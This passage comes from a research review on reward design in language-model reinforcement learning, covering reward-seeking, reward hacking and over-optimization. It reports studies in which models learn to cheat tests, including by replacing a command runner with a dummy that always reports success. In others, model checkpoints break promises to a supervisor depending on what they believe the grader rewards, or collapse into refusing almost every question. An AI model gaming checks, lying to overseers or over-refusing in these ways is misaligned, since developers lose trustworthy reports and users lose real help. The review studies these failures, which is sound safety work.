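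Rewarding a model directly for abstaining is riskier. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes agents that search for information before answering. With a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, an agent that started reinforcement learning without preparatory fine-tuning ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. GRPO's scaling probably contributed, because a lone refusal in a group of failures gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would.

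### Working for the task or for the grader

A policy can give correct, well-calibrated answers for the wrong reason. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that is trying to do what the developers want, and no task score can distinguish the two. The models behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

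Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such disagreements artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt was unreliable because capable models recognized the conflict as a test, so the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because the fine-tuned model could simply imitate the behavior.

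Changing one belief at a time isn't enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. In a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the grader gap as

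$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. Each rate is the share of outputs that have feature $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model favoured users instead. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers convert each rate $p$ to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. This lets them compare features with different starting rates. In log-odds, the gap in this example is 2.2.

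They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three coding style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, which served as a control. With six pairings of parties, three style choices and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

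Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from early to late in training for every pairing that included the grader, but changed comparatively little for the others. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, all six gaps should have grown. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer agentic ones.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool that it needs to finish the task.

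| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if grader rewards completion | Promises broken if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It behaved much the same when it believed that the grader rewards completion, but it kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore depended on what it believed would be rewarded, and a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

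All of this comes from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Comparing models before and after a known kind of training gives better evidence of cause. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned more than how to do that. The smaller increase for Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less strongly. It may also be because the documents were about OpenAI, which developed gpt-oss but not Kimi.

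As a further check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb or recall the documents.

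### How far learned cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. If that happened routinely, training with a flawed coding verifier could make a model misbehave on tasks that have nothing to do with code.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found very little egregious misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without telling either model that exploits existed. Both learned to cheat, and also tried to cheat more often in environments they hadn't trained on. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it couldn't overwrite the tests, it learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

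Yet on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both models scored about zero before and after training, apart from occasional failures on one test that Kimi had also failed at the start. In another run, the instructions described cheating as profoundly unsafe, but training still rewarded it. The model ignored the instructions and still showed no wider misalignment. Neither model was immune to broad misalignment, since supervised fine-tuning did produce it in both.

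The two research teams interpret such models differently. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, because in unfamiliar settings the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Højmark and colleagues interpret the large grader gaps as a sign of a broad tendency to satisfy graders. But their evidence comes entirely from coding, which is where Yudelson and Ivanov saw the most cheating. Measuring the grader gap on other kinds of task would help show which interpretation is right.

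Even an exploit that generalizes only a little can be hard to detect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports experiments in four artificial environments with built-in loopholes. Exploits generalized to other situations in limited ways, and in some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the exploit became more common.

### Good behaviour can spread as well

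If training can make a model better in many respects at once, developers might not need to find and fix each side effect separately. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. In an otherwise standard training run, they included a small share of conversations designed to teach traits such as truthfulness, humility and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained with the same computing power.

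Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other domains, and training with no health or science conversations still improved health scores based on physicians' criteria. Hostile prompts were also less likely to make the model give harmful advice, though it responded normally to prompts that asked for better advice.

This result weakens the case for treating side effects as many separate harms. But it also supports measuring them, because a small amount of training data changed dozens of behaviours that the reward didn't score, and the researchers needed a large set of evaluations to detect the changes.

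We know less about how long the improvements last. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine deteriorated much less than the comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that training models to follow a written character did not prevent them from learning to hack when later reinforcement learning rewarded hacking.

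A reward-seeking model would probably do well on most alignment evaluations too, so the 44 improvements don't show why the model behaves better. Measuring the grader gap with and without the trait training would test this directly.

### Keeping the programme to a manageable size

Nobody can list everything that training might change, so research on side effects has no natural stopping point. Adding more tests also produces more false alarms. A researcher who ran 53 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold on a training run that had changed nothing would have a 93% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Work on preference rewards or test suites has the advantage of a clearer target.

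Researchers can make the problem manageable by choosing a few measurements before training and applying them to early and late checkpoints of the same run. They would need several runs with different random seeds, and a comparison model that learns similar reasoning by imitation. Judging by Tu and colleagues' figures, researchers without that comparison could mistake the effects of learning to reason at length for effects of the verifier. Tu and colleagues also recommend giving the compared models equal numbers of attempts, tracking calibration and abstention, stress-testing any model used as a judge, and checking whether the test questions appeared in the training data.

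To assess code quality, reviewers could judge test-passing patches from both checkpoints without knowing which was which, with human patches mixed in as METR did. If reviewers also recorded the reason for each rejection, researchers could distinguish poor style from bugs that the tests missed.

Calibration tests should include subjects outside the training data, where Damani and colleagues found that calibration worsened. The tests should also report accuracy alongside calibration error, and include both answerable and unanswerable questions so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

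Researchers could study motivation by reusing the synthetic documents that Højmark and colleagues have published. A smaller version of their experiment could use one coding-style choice and two pairings of parties, the grader against users and users against European Union law. It would need four fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint instead of 36. Because a small gap is hard to interpret, the experiment should also include a model already known to favour its grader.

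A developer who finds a harmful side effect will be tempted to add the measurement to the reward. The squared penalty worked for calibration, but the 0.05 reward for refusing produced a model that refused almost everything. Whatever developers add to the reward, they need to keep some tests of the same behaviour out of training to tell whether the policy has improved or has only learned to score well.

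## How much of frontier training still uses learned rewards

Reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR still use large amounts of preference training, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some accounts suggest that frontier laboratories have stopped using learned rewards, which would make research on preference reward models mostly of historical interest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents RLVR as an improvement on preference training that removes the need for human feedback. This is compatible with Lambert's account, because the survey describes a method and Lambert describes whole training pipelines.

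Reports on open-weight models mostly support Lambert's view. Several laboratories still use learned rewards, but these increasingly come from language models that apply a rubric, and preference data now play a secondary role.

### DeepSeek's pipeline

For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, DeepSeek defined each reinforcement learning task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. It kept its training algorithm unchanged and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its tasks. The account of post-training doesn't mention preference models, but this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek used none, because the account mostly covers coding and agentic work, while the last stage of training covered every domain.

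*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from a few months earlier, is more explicit. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual scalar (single-number) preference reward model with a generative reward model, which evaluates the policy's work using training data built around rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so DeepSeek trains one network both to answer and to judge, using reinforcement learning for both. The company says this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no measurements with the claim.

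Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* says language-model judges are known to favor their own responses. When a policy grades itself, this bias may matter less under GRPO, which DeepSeek used, because all the responses in a group come from the same policy. Subtracting the group's average reward removes any bonus the judge gives equally to all of them, but it doesn't correct errors caused by gaps in the policy's own knowledge. Wolfe also notes that judges struggle with prompts they can't solve themselves. A policy may therefore write a false claim and then approve it.

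DeepSeek was much warier of learned rewards in January 2025. It used them for DeepSeek-R1's general tasks but not its reasoning tasks, where it feared reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also wrote that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires infrastructure for retraining that model.

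DeepSeek's newer design is a smaller reversal than it looks, because it changes only the tasks that already used a learned reward, replacing one kind of learned reward with another. DeepSeek still uses rules and tests wherever they work, as it did for R1.

Wolfe's account of rubrics suggests several reasons for a laboratory to make that change. A preference label records which response someone liked but not why, so a developer can't easily adjust one quality without affecting the others. Training a separate reward model for each quality would multiply the data needed. Safety rules also change often, and each change could require new comparisons, but a developer can edit a rubric in minutes. These reasons don't imply that a rubric grader is harder to exploit.

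### Other open-weight laboratories

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had adopted a similar division by July 2025. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reader's notes, Kimi K2 received verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its responses against rubrics. *Kimi K2* (Nain, 2025) reports that Moonshot first trained this critic on preference datasets, and that a judge model used rubrics to assess safety.

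Preference data can therefore shape a reward even when the final pipeline contains no preference reward model. If the comparisons favoured long or flattering answers, the critic could learn to score such answers higher wherever the rubrics did not determine the score. Research on preference rewards would still apply to that first stage of the critic's training, though its formulas might not describe what happens later.

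*Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, explains that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and combined them into a single model. Three of the nine were general teachers, but this doesn't necessarily mean that learned rewards supplied a third of the training, because general tasks can include some that a program can check.

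Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, trained *GLM-5* (2026) first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, and then on general ones. If learned rewards are concentrated in the general stage, as they are in the DeepSeek and Moonshot pipelines, they come last and may affect the finished model's manner more than their share of the computation suggests. Z.ai limits this effect by also training the model to preserve what it learned in earlier stages.

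Smaller projects combine the same kinds of reward. *Thomson* (2026) uses verifiable rewards wherever a program can determine the outcome and language-model judges for open-ended qualities such as style. Its developers calibrate the judges against experts' preferences. Because experts can't review every change to a judge's prompt or rubric, the developers first check whether the new version scores consistently, though they acknowledge that consistent scores may not match what experts want. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one learned judge awards credit on rubrics, and a separate learned judge sets the reward to zero if the policy tried to earn that credit through a shortcut, such as manipulating the evaluator.

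The table sets out the four pipelines with the clearest division between kinds of reward.

| Model | Rules or tests | Learned reward | Where human preferences enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson (August 2026) | Tasks with an outcome a program can determine | Judges for open-ended qualities | Experts' preferences calibrate the judges |
| DeepSeek-V4 (June 2026) | Easy-to-verify tasks | The policy as grader, guided by rubrics, for hard-to-verify tasks | A small set of human annotations |
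| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Mathematics, code and logic puzzles | The policy as critic, comparing pairs of responses against rubrics | Preference datasets used to start the critic |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reasoning tasks | Reward models for general tasks | Training data for the reward models |

None of these entries specifies whether the grader has a reference answer. DeepSeek-V3's reward model graded some responses with a reference and others without one. This difference matters for research because a grader with a reference mainly has to check whether the response agrees with it, while a grader without one has to assess the response's quality without that comparison.

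In his table of reasoning models from 2025, Lambert describes the training recipe for Alibaba's Qwen 3, released that May, as similar to R1's. If the similarity extends to general tasks, Qwen 3's training, like R1's, combined rule-based rewards with learned reward models, but Lambert's one-line description doesn't give enough detail to confirm that.

Better evidence is available for two models in the same table. Nvidia published the recipe, the code and most of the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, and the Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of OLMo 3 Think, with its checkpoints and data. Researchers could count the published reinforcement learning prompts by reward type. But these models have about 30 billion parameters, and a count wouldn't show what laboratories do with models many times larger.

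### When models write the verifiers

The distinction between verifiers and learned rewards is also becoming less clear, because laboratories increasingly use models to write the tests. At DeepSeek, one agent decides whether a software project can run in a container and be checked automatically, then designs a task and lists what a solution must achieve. Another agent writes the test code. Several agents attempt the task, an inspector reviews their attempts for errors and opportunities to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to make its models better at constructing tasks, rewarding them for tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws.

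*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai similarly used agents to build environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals, because it needed more environments than its developers could build. The agents write verifiers without seeing the reference solution. Z.ai then checks, among other things, that a verifier gives no reward for doing nothing, and uses records of attempted solutions to find and remove shortcuts.

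It makes sense to classify these cases as verifiers, because a program still returns the reward during training. A policy can't pass a fixed test through persuasion, as it sometimes can with a grader. But a model's judgement determined what the test checks. If one model writes thousands of test suites and tends to omit the same kind of case, the same exploit could work on many tasks, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that training amplifies shared exploits most. It would be worth checking whether test suites written by one model share more omissions than those written by many people.

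Greater use of automatic checking hasn't removed the incentive to cheat. DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking while training V4.1-Flash. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system, and others obtained leaked answers through services that mirror software packages.

In this pipeline, human feedback now also helps determine which tasks the model practises. DeepSeek's employees submit complaints and examples of failures, the company turns them into new training environments, and a verification system decides whether the model succeeded. Little overoptimization research covers this use of feedback. The model can't over-optimize the complaints because they aren't used as a score, but a laboratory could still end up training on whatever its most vocal users notice.

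### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The companies with the strongest models have published less about the mix of rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the model's pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

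OpenAI's remark is good evidence that grading influences how its models behave, not just how well they solve problems. But it doesn't show how much of the effect came from grading rather than the other changes. "Grading" also doesn't necessarily mean a learned grader, since a stricter test suite would fit the description too. The clearest official evidence that OpenAI uses learned rewards is still its account of the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, which is more than a year old.

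Wolfe cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment as examples of deriving a training signal from written principles. In both, a language model reads the principles and uses them to generate training data or evaluate responses, so a developer can revise the principles without asking people for a new set of comparisons. Both companies have therefore worked on rewards that depend on a model's judgement, but the published methods don't show how much of a current model's training uses them. There is even less basis for assuming that Google DeepMind's mix of rewards resembles OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

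### Tasks, compute and influence

Even if a laboratory fully described its rewards, the share of training that uses learned rewards would depend on how it is measured. Learned rewards could account for most of the tasks, a small part of the computing power, and much of what users notice.

Suppose a laboratory trains on 10,000 coding tasks scored by test suites and 30,000 general prompts scored by a learned rubric grader. The policy attempts each one eight times, generating 40,000 tokens per coding attempt and 1,000 per general response. Learned rewards then cover 75% of the tasks but 7% of the generated tokens, because the coding attempts total 3.2 billion tokens and the general responses total 240 million.

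The grader also uses compute. If it processes 2,000 tokens for each general response, that adds 480 million tokens and raises the share connected with learned rewards to 18%. The true share would also depend on the grader's size and the compute needed to run the tests. These figures are invented, but long agentic tasks create the same kind of imbalance in practice. According to the commentary on Kimi K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments in which agents can act) across training and evaluation. At that scale, tasks scored by verifiers plausibly account for most of the compute in reinforcement learning, even if graders cover many of the prompts.

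Neither share measures how much a reward influences the model's final behaviour. To measure that, a laboratory would have to repeat the training without that reward, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models. A reward used on few prompts can still have broad effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for instance, improved a model on most of their evaluations by including a small share of conversations about beneficial traits in its training.

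The effects of different rewards also needn't add up to 100%. If a rubric and a preference reward both discourage flattery, removing either might change little, while removing both might change a lot. A laboratory that tests each reward separately could therefore find that none has much effect and miss their combined effect. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy episode also involved an interaction between reward signals.

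Distillation, the step that Moonshot used to combine its teachers, makes the accounting harder still. DeepSeek-V4 ended its training the same way, replacing a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. The student writes responses, and training makes its probabilities more like those of the relevant teachers by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

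where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that teacher. The KL divergence here measures the distance between student and teacher, not the distance from the starting policy. It is zero when their probabilities match.

No reward appears in this formula, but each teacher's behaviour reflects the rewards it was trained on, so looking only at the last stage would miss the influence of learned rewards. If a writing teacher had learned to pad its answers to satisfy a rubric, the student would learn to pad them too. However, the student has no incentive to pad more than its teacher does, whereas optimizing it against the grader might lead it to do so. Overoptimization in such a pipeline would mostly happen during the teachers' training, and the final model would inherit it. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek increased the number of teachers to more than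 40, so tracing a habit to the reward that caused it could require records from dozens of earlier training runs.

### What disclosure would settle the matter

Evidence from open-weight models shows that learned rewards are still in use. It also weakens the case for concentrating research on scalar preference models, since DeepSeek has dropped them and Moonshot was already using a critic with rubrics in 2025. Preference data remain important for starting or calibrating graders, so studying how errors in those data pass into a grader is probably more useful than developing more precise scaling laws for the older reward models. It is uncertain how far these conclusions apply to closed models.

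Outsiders can't currently determine what share of compute at any of the three closed laboratories uses learned rewards, or how much those rewards influence the models. A short table in each system card would provide much of this information. For every reinforcement learning stage, it could list the type of reward, the number of prompts and generated tokens, and the compute the graders used. Where several rewards apply to the same response, it would also need their weights, because a grader that contributes 1% of a score would otherwise look the same as one that contributes 90%. Laboratories that use distillation could provide these figures for each teacher, along with the teacher's weight in the final stage. They could publish all of this without releasing their prompts or rubrics.

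Measuring how much learned rewards influence a model's behaviour would take an experiment. A laboratory could train smaller versions of the model with all the rewards, without the learned ones, and with a different grader in place of the learned ones, then publish how their behaviour differed. For GPT-6 Astra, the most informative comparison would keep the new pretraining data and restore the old grading. If serious misbehaviour then returned to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the change in grading would explain most of the improvement.

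## Whether small-model studies with synthetic gold rewards carry over to frontier training

Developers still use learned rewards, but most measurements of how far a developer can safely optimize against one come from studies of small models with a synthetic gold reward. The 2022 scaling laws for reward model overoptimization are the best-known example, and Aouad and colleagues used the same method this year.

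Gao and colleagues warned that results from their synthetic setting might not transfer, because different reward models tend to make correlated errors. They also made several assumptions that fit frontier training less well now.

| | 2022 set-up | Current frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Fixed throughout a run | Graders that train alongside the policy, and tests that developers repair |
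| Standard of success | A larger reward model | What users and developers actually want |
| Task | One answer to one prompt | Often dozens of steps with tools |
| Divergence | About 10 nats in best-of-n sampling, more in reinforcement learning | Long runs, often with little or no KL penalty |
| Score | One number with no upper limit | Pass or fail, rubric totals, or several rewards combined |
| Policy | Too weak to manipulate its grader | Able to reason about what the grader accepts |

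### What changes when the assumptions fail

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what happens when the proxy changes during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. After about 180 steps, when the model was cheating on 40% of its attempts, they copied it and trained each copy with a different reward.

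Blocking two of the three exploits moved the cheating to the third, which appeared in 49% to 61% of attempts within 60 steps. Training on complete tests cut cheating to 3%. But when the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Gao and colleagues' calculation for repeated rounds of training assumes the same coefficients in every round, but this result suggests that a policy's history can change them.

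Longer tasks add an exploration problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to navigate small text-based grids. In one game, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The policies learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward reached about 22, while a hidden score for real progress ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The untrained models showed no such gap. Stopping training early would not have produced a good policy, because none of the policies ever tried a full lap.

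The group size may have contributed. Çağatan and Zhao sampled four attempts at a time, so a strategy that the policy uses in 1% of attempts would appear in 4% of groups, compared with 47% if each group had 64 attempts. They tried several other remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration, but did not report varying the group size.

Long tasks also make divergence harder to interpret. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. If each token contributes an average of 0.001 nats, the total is 0.2 nats for a 200-token answer and 40 nats for a 40,000-token coding attempt. A safe limit measured on short answers is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for an agent. Li and colleagues note that RLVR often uses little or no KL penalty, and Lyu and colleagues used none.

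The assumption that a policy knows nothing about its grader now looks doubtful even for fairly small models. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked their model whether solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and why. Two language models scored its replies. The model could judge correctness from around step 27, predict the tests' verdicts from step 47 and explain exploits from step 103, before sustained cheating began at step 164.

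This knowledge helped predict how much the model would cheat later. Among checkpoints that cheated on less than 5% of attempts, those with little of this knowledge cheated on 5% of attempts 20 steps later, while those with the most cheated on 37%. A curve that depends only on divergence can't capture this difference. The exploits were planted and the experiment covered only coding, but the result fits the evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking during training.

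### When the proxy and the gold reward share a blind spot

A learned gold reward can also fail to detect harm from optimizing the proxy. Suppose useful detail, $x$, helps readers and invented citations, $y$, harm them, so a response's true quality is $T = x - y$. Neither reward model can tell invented citations from real ones, and both have learned to score citations positively. The proxy score is $P = x + y$. The gold model gives citations half as much weight, so its score is $G = x + y/2$.

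| Stage of training | Useful detail | Invented citations | Proxy | Learned gold | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| End | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | −1 |

True quality peaks in the middle and ends below its starting point, but a researcher with only the learned gold reward would see that reward rise throughout and conclude that overoptimization had not begun. The measured gap, $P - G$, is $y/2$, which is only a quarter of the real gap, $P - T = 2y$.

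A study might also overstate the damage if the gold model gives low scores to good answers because they look unfamiliar. But understatement is the greater worry when the proxy and gold models have similar training, because optimization favors responses that the proxy overrates. If the gold model overrates them too, the results won't show the error. Mahmoud and colleagues found a real case of this, in which a strong panel's preference reversed when it stopped using the rubrics.

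### Replacing the learned gold with an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the user's role. The policy must explain the decision in two to four sentences. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision by itself and contains no unnecessary features.

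The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason, with recall $R$, the largest share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The program subtracts penalties when an explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features and only three of them matter, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its reward is 0.55.

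The researchers built seven flawed verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 150 steps. The exact program scored every response, but those scores didn't affect training. Before training, the policy's true reward on unseen rules was 0.731. Where the table gives two results for the same verifier, they come from different random seeds.

| Verifier | Flaw | True reward after training |
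|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse features | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821 (5%); 0.678, 0.648 (15%); 0.641 (30%) |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
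| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier produced clear overoptimization. Citing an extra feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to cite almost every feature. In the first run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching for long answers would have missed the change.

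Outcome-only reward instead gave the policy too little signal to learn from. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so whole groups received the same score and 137 of the 150 steps provided no signal. The final true reward, 0.714, was within the margin of error of the starting value.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although the researchers had informally expected the policy to hack it. It initially overrated explanations (0.884 against a true 0.731) but mostly ranked them correctly. This is limited support for model-based graders because there was only one run. The judge also had a much easier task than a rubric grader, since it only identified which features an explanation cited and the program calculated the reward.

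Random noise did more harm than earlier experiments on random errors would suggest. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time alters about 80% of explanations, and both runs at that noise level ended below the starting score. The noisy verifier also gave low scores, so a developer would have had a warning.

To compare the runs, Arunkumar and colleagues defined damage as the true reward lost relative to training with the exact program. They found that

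$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, and $u$ is the share of training steps that carry any learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, giving a fitted damage of 0.21. The actual damage was 0.20.

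They then rebuilt the experiment in different software and ran it in eight further configurations, using two models. The sufficiency verifier again caused damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Verifiers that overrated explanations again did more harm for a given amount of ranking error. The broad ordering also stayed the same, with the sufficiency verifier always doing more damage than outdated rules. Finer differences were mostly within the margin of error, and one outcome-only run did as much damage as the matching sufficiency run.

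The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and length of training did not explain the gap. The policy's initial skill mattered, since better preparation before reinforcement learning raised the damage for one model from 0.017 to 0.087. With the new coefficient for overrating verifiers, 0.565, the formula would have put the damage in the first sufficiency run at 0.06 instead of 0.21. If new software can change the measured damage this much at 4 billion parameters, the original number is a poor basis for predictions about a frontier model.

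Even an exact gold reward can fail to show that training has made a policy worse. The researchers tested their policies on five real sets of access rules held out of training. The policy that cited almost everything had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, because indiscriminate citation happens to score well on those rules. The difference was within the margin of error, but the score did not reveal the indiscriminate citation.

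### Hacking and model size

An older study gives a strong reason to doubt that small-model results will hold at scale. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents that were not language models on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, varying the networks' size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In a traffic simulation, the flaw did not show up in small networks, which let a car merge onto a highway. Larger networks stopped the car from merging, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck.

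Recent work with language models shows no such consistent trend. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, exploitation of the weak grader rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao found the same back-and-forth exploit in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 almost never took a shortcut that the much smaller GPT-5 nano used often.

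Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models hacked the reward less often but still did so. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but one of the rewards scored only the form of the output and favoured refusals. With that reward, the share of responses judged to be hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the policies, so it could miss some of the same errors they do.

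These results are easier to reconcile if size affects both a model's ability to do the task and its ability to find exploits. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems and exploits a flaw on another 5%, so exploits make up a third of its accepted answers. A larger model might solve 60% and exploit the flaw on 10%, which lowers the share to 14%. If it solves 5% of a harder set of problems and exploits the flaw on 10%, the share is 67%. The share of exploits would then fall with size on a fixed set of tasks, but not for a laboratory that gives its models harder tasks as they improve.

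There is some evidence that models cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five commercial and open models on games with built-in exploits, and most cheated more as the games became harder. But harder tasks can also be harder to cheat on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in a setting where they learned to cheat, then tested them on other coding problems. They cheated less on the harder set, where cheating accounted for at most 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests.

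Training may matter as much as model size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one model family. It also advises against combining different kinds of hacking into one rate, which is another reason to compare these studies cautiously.

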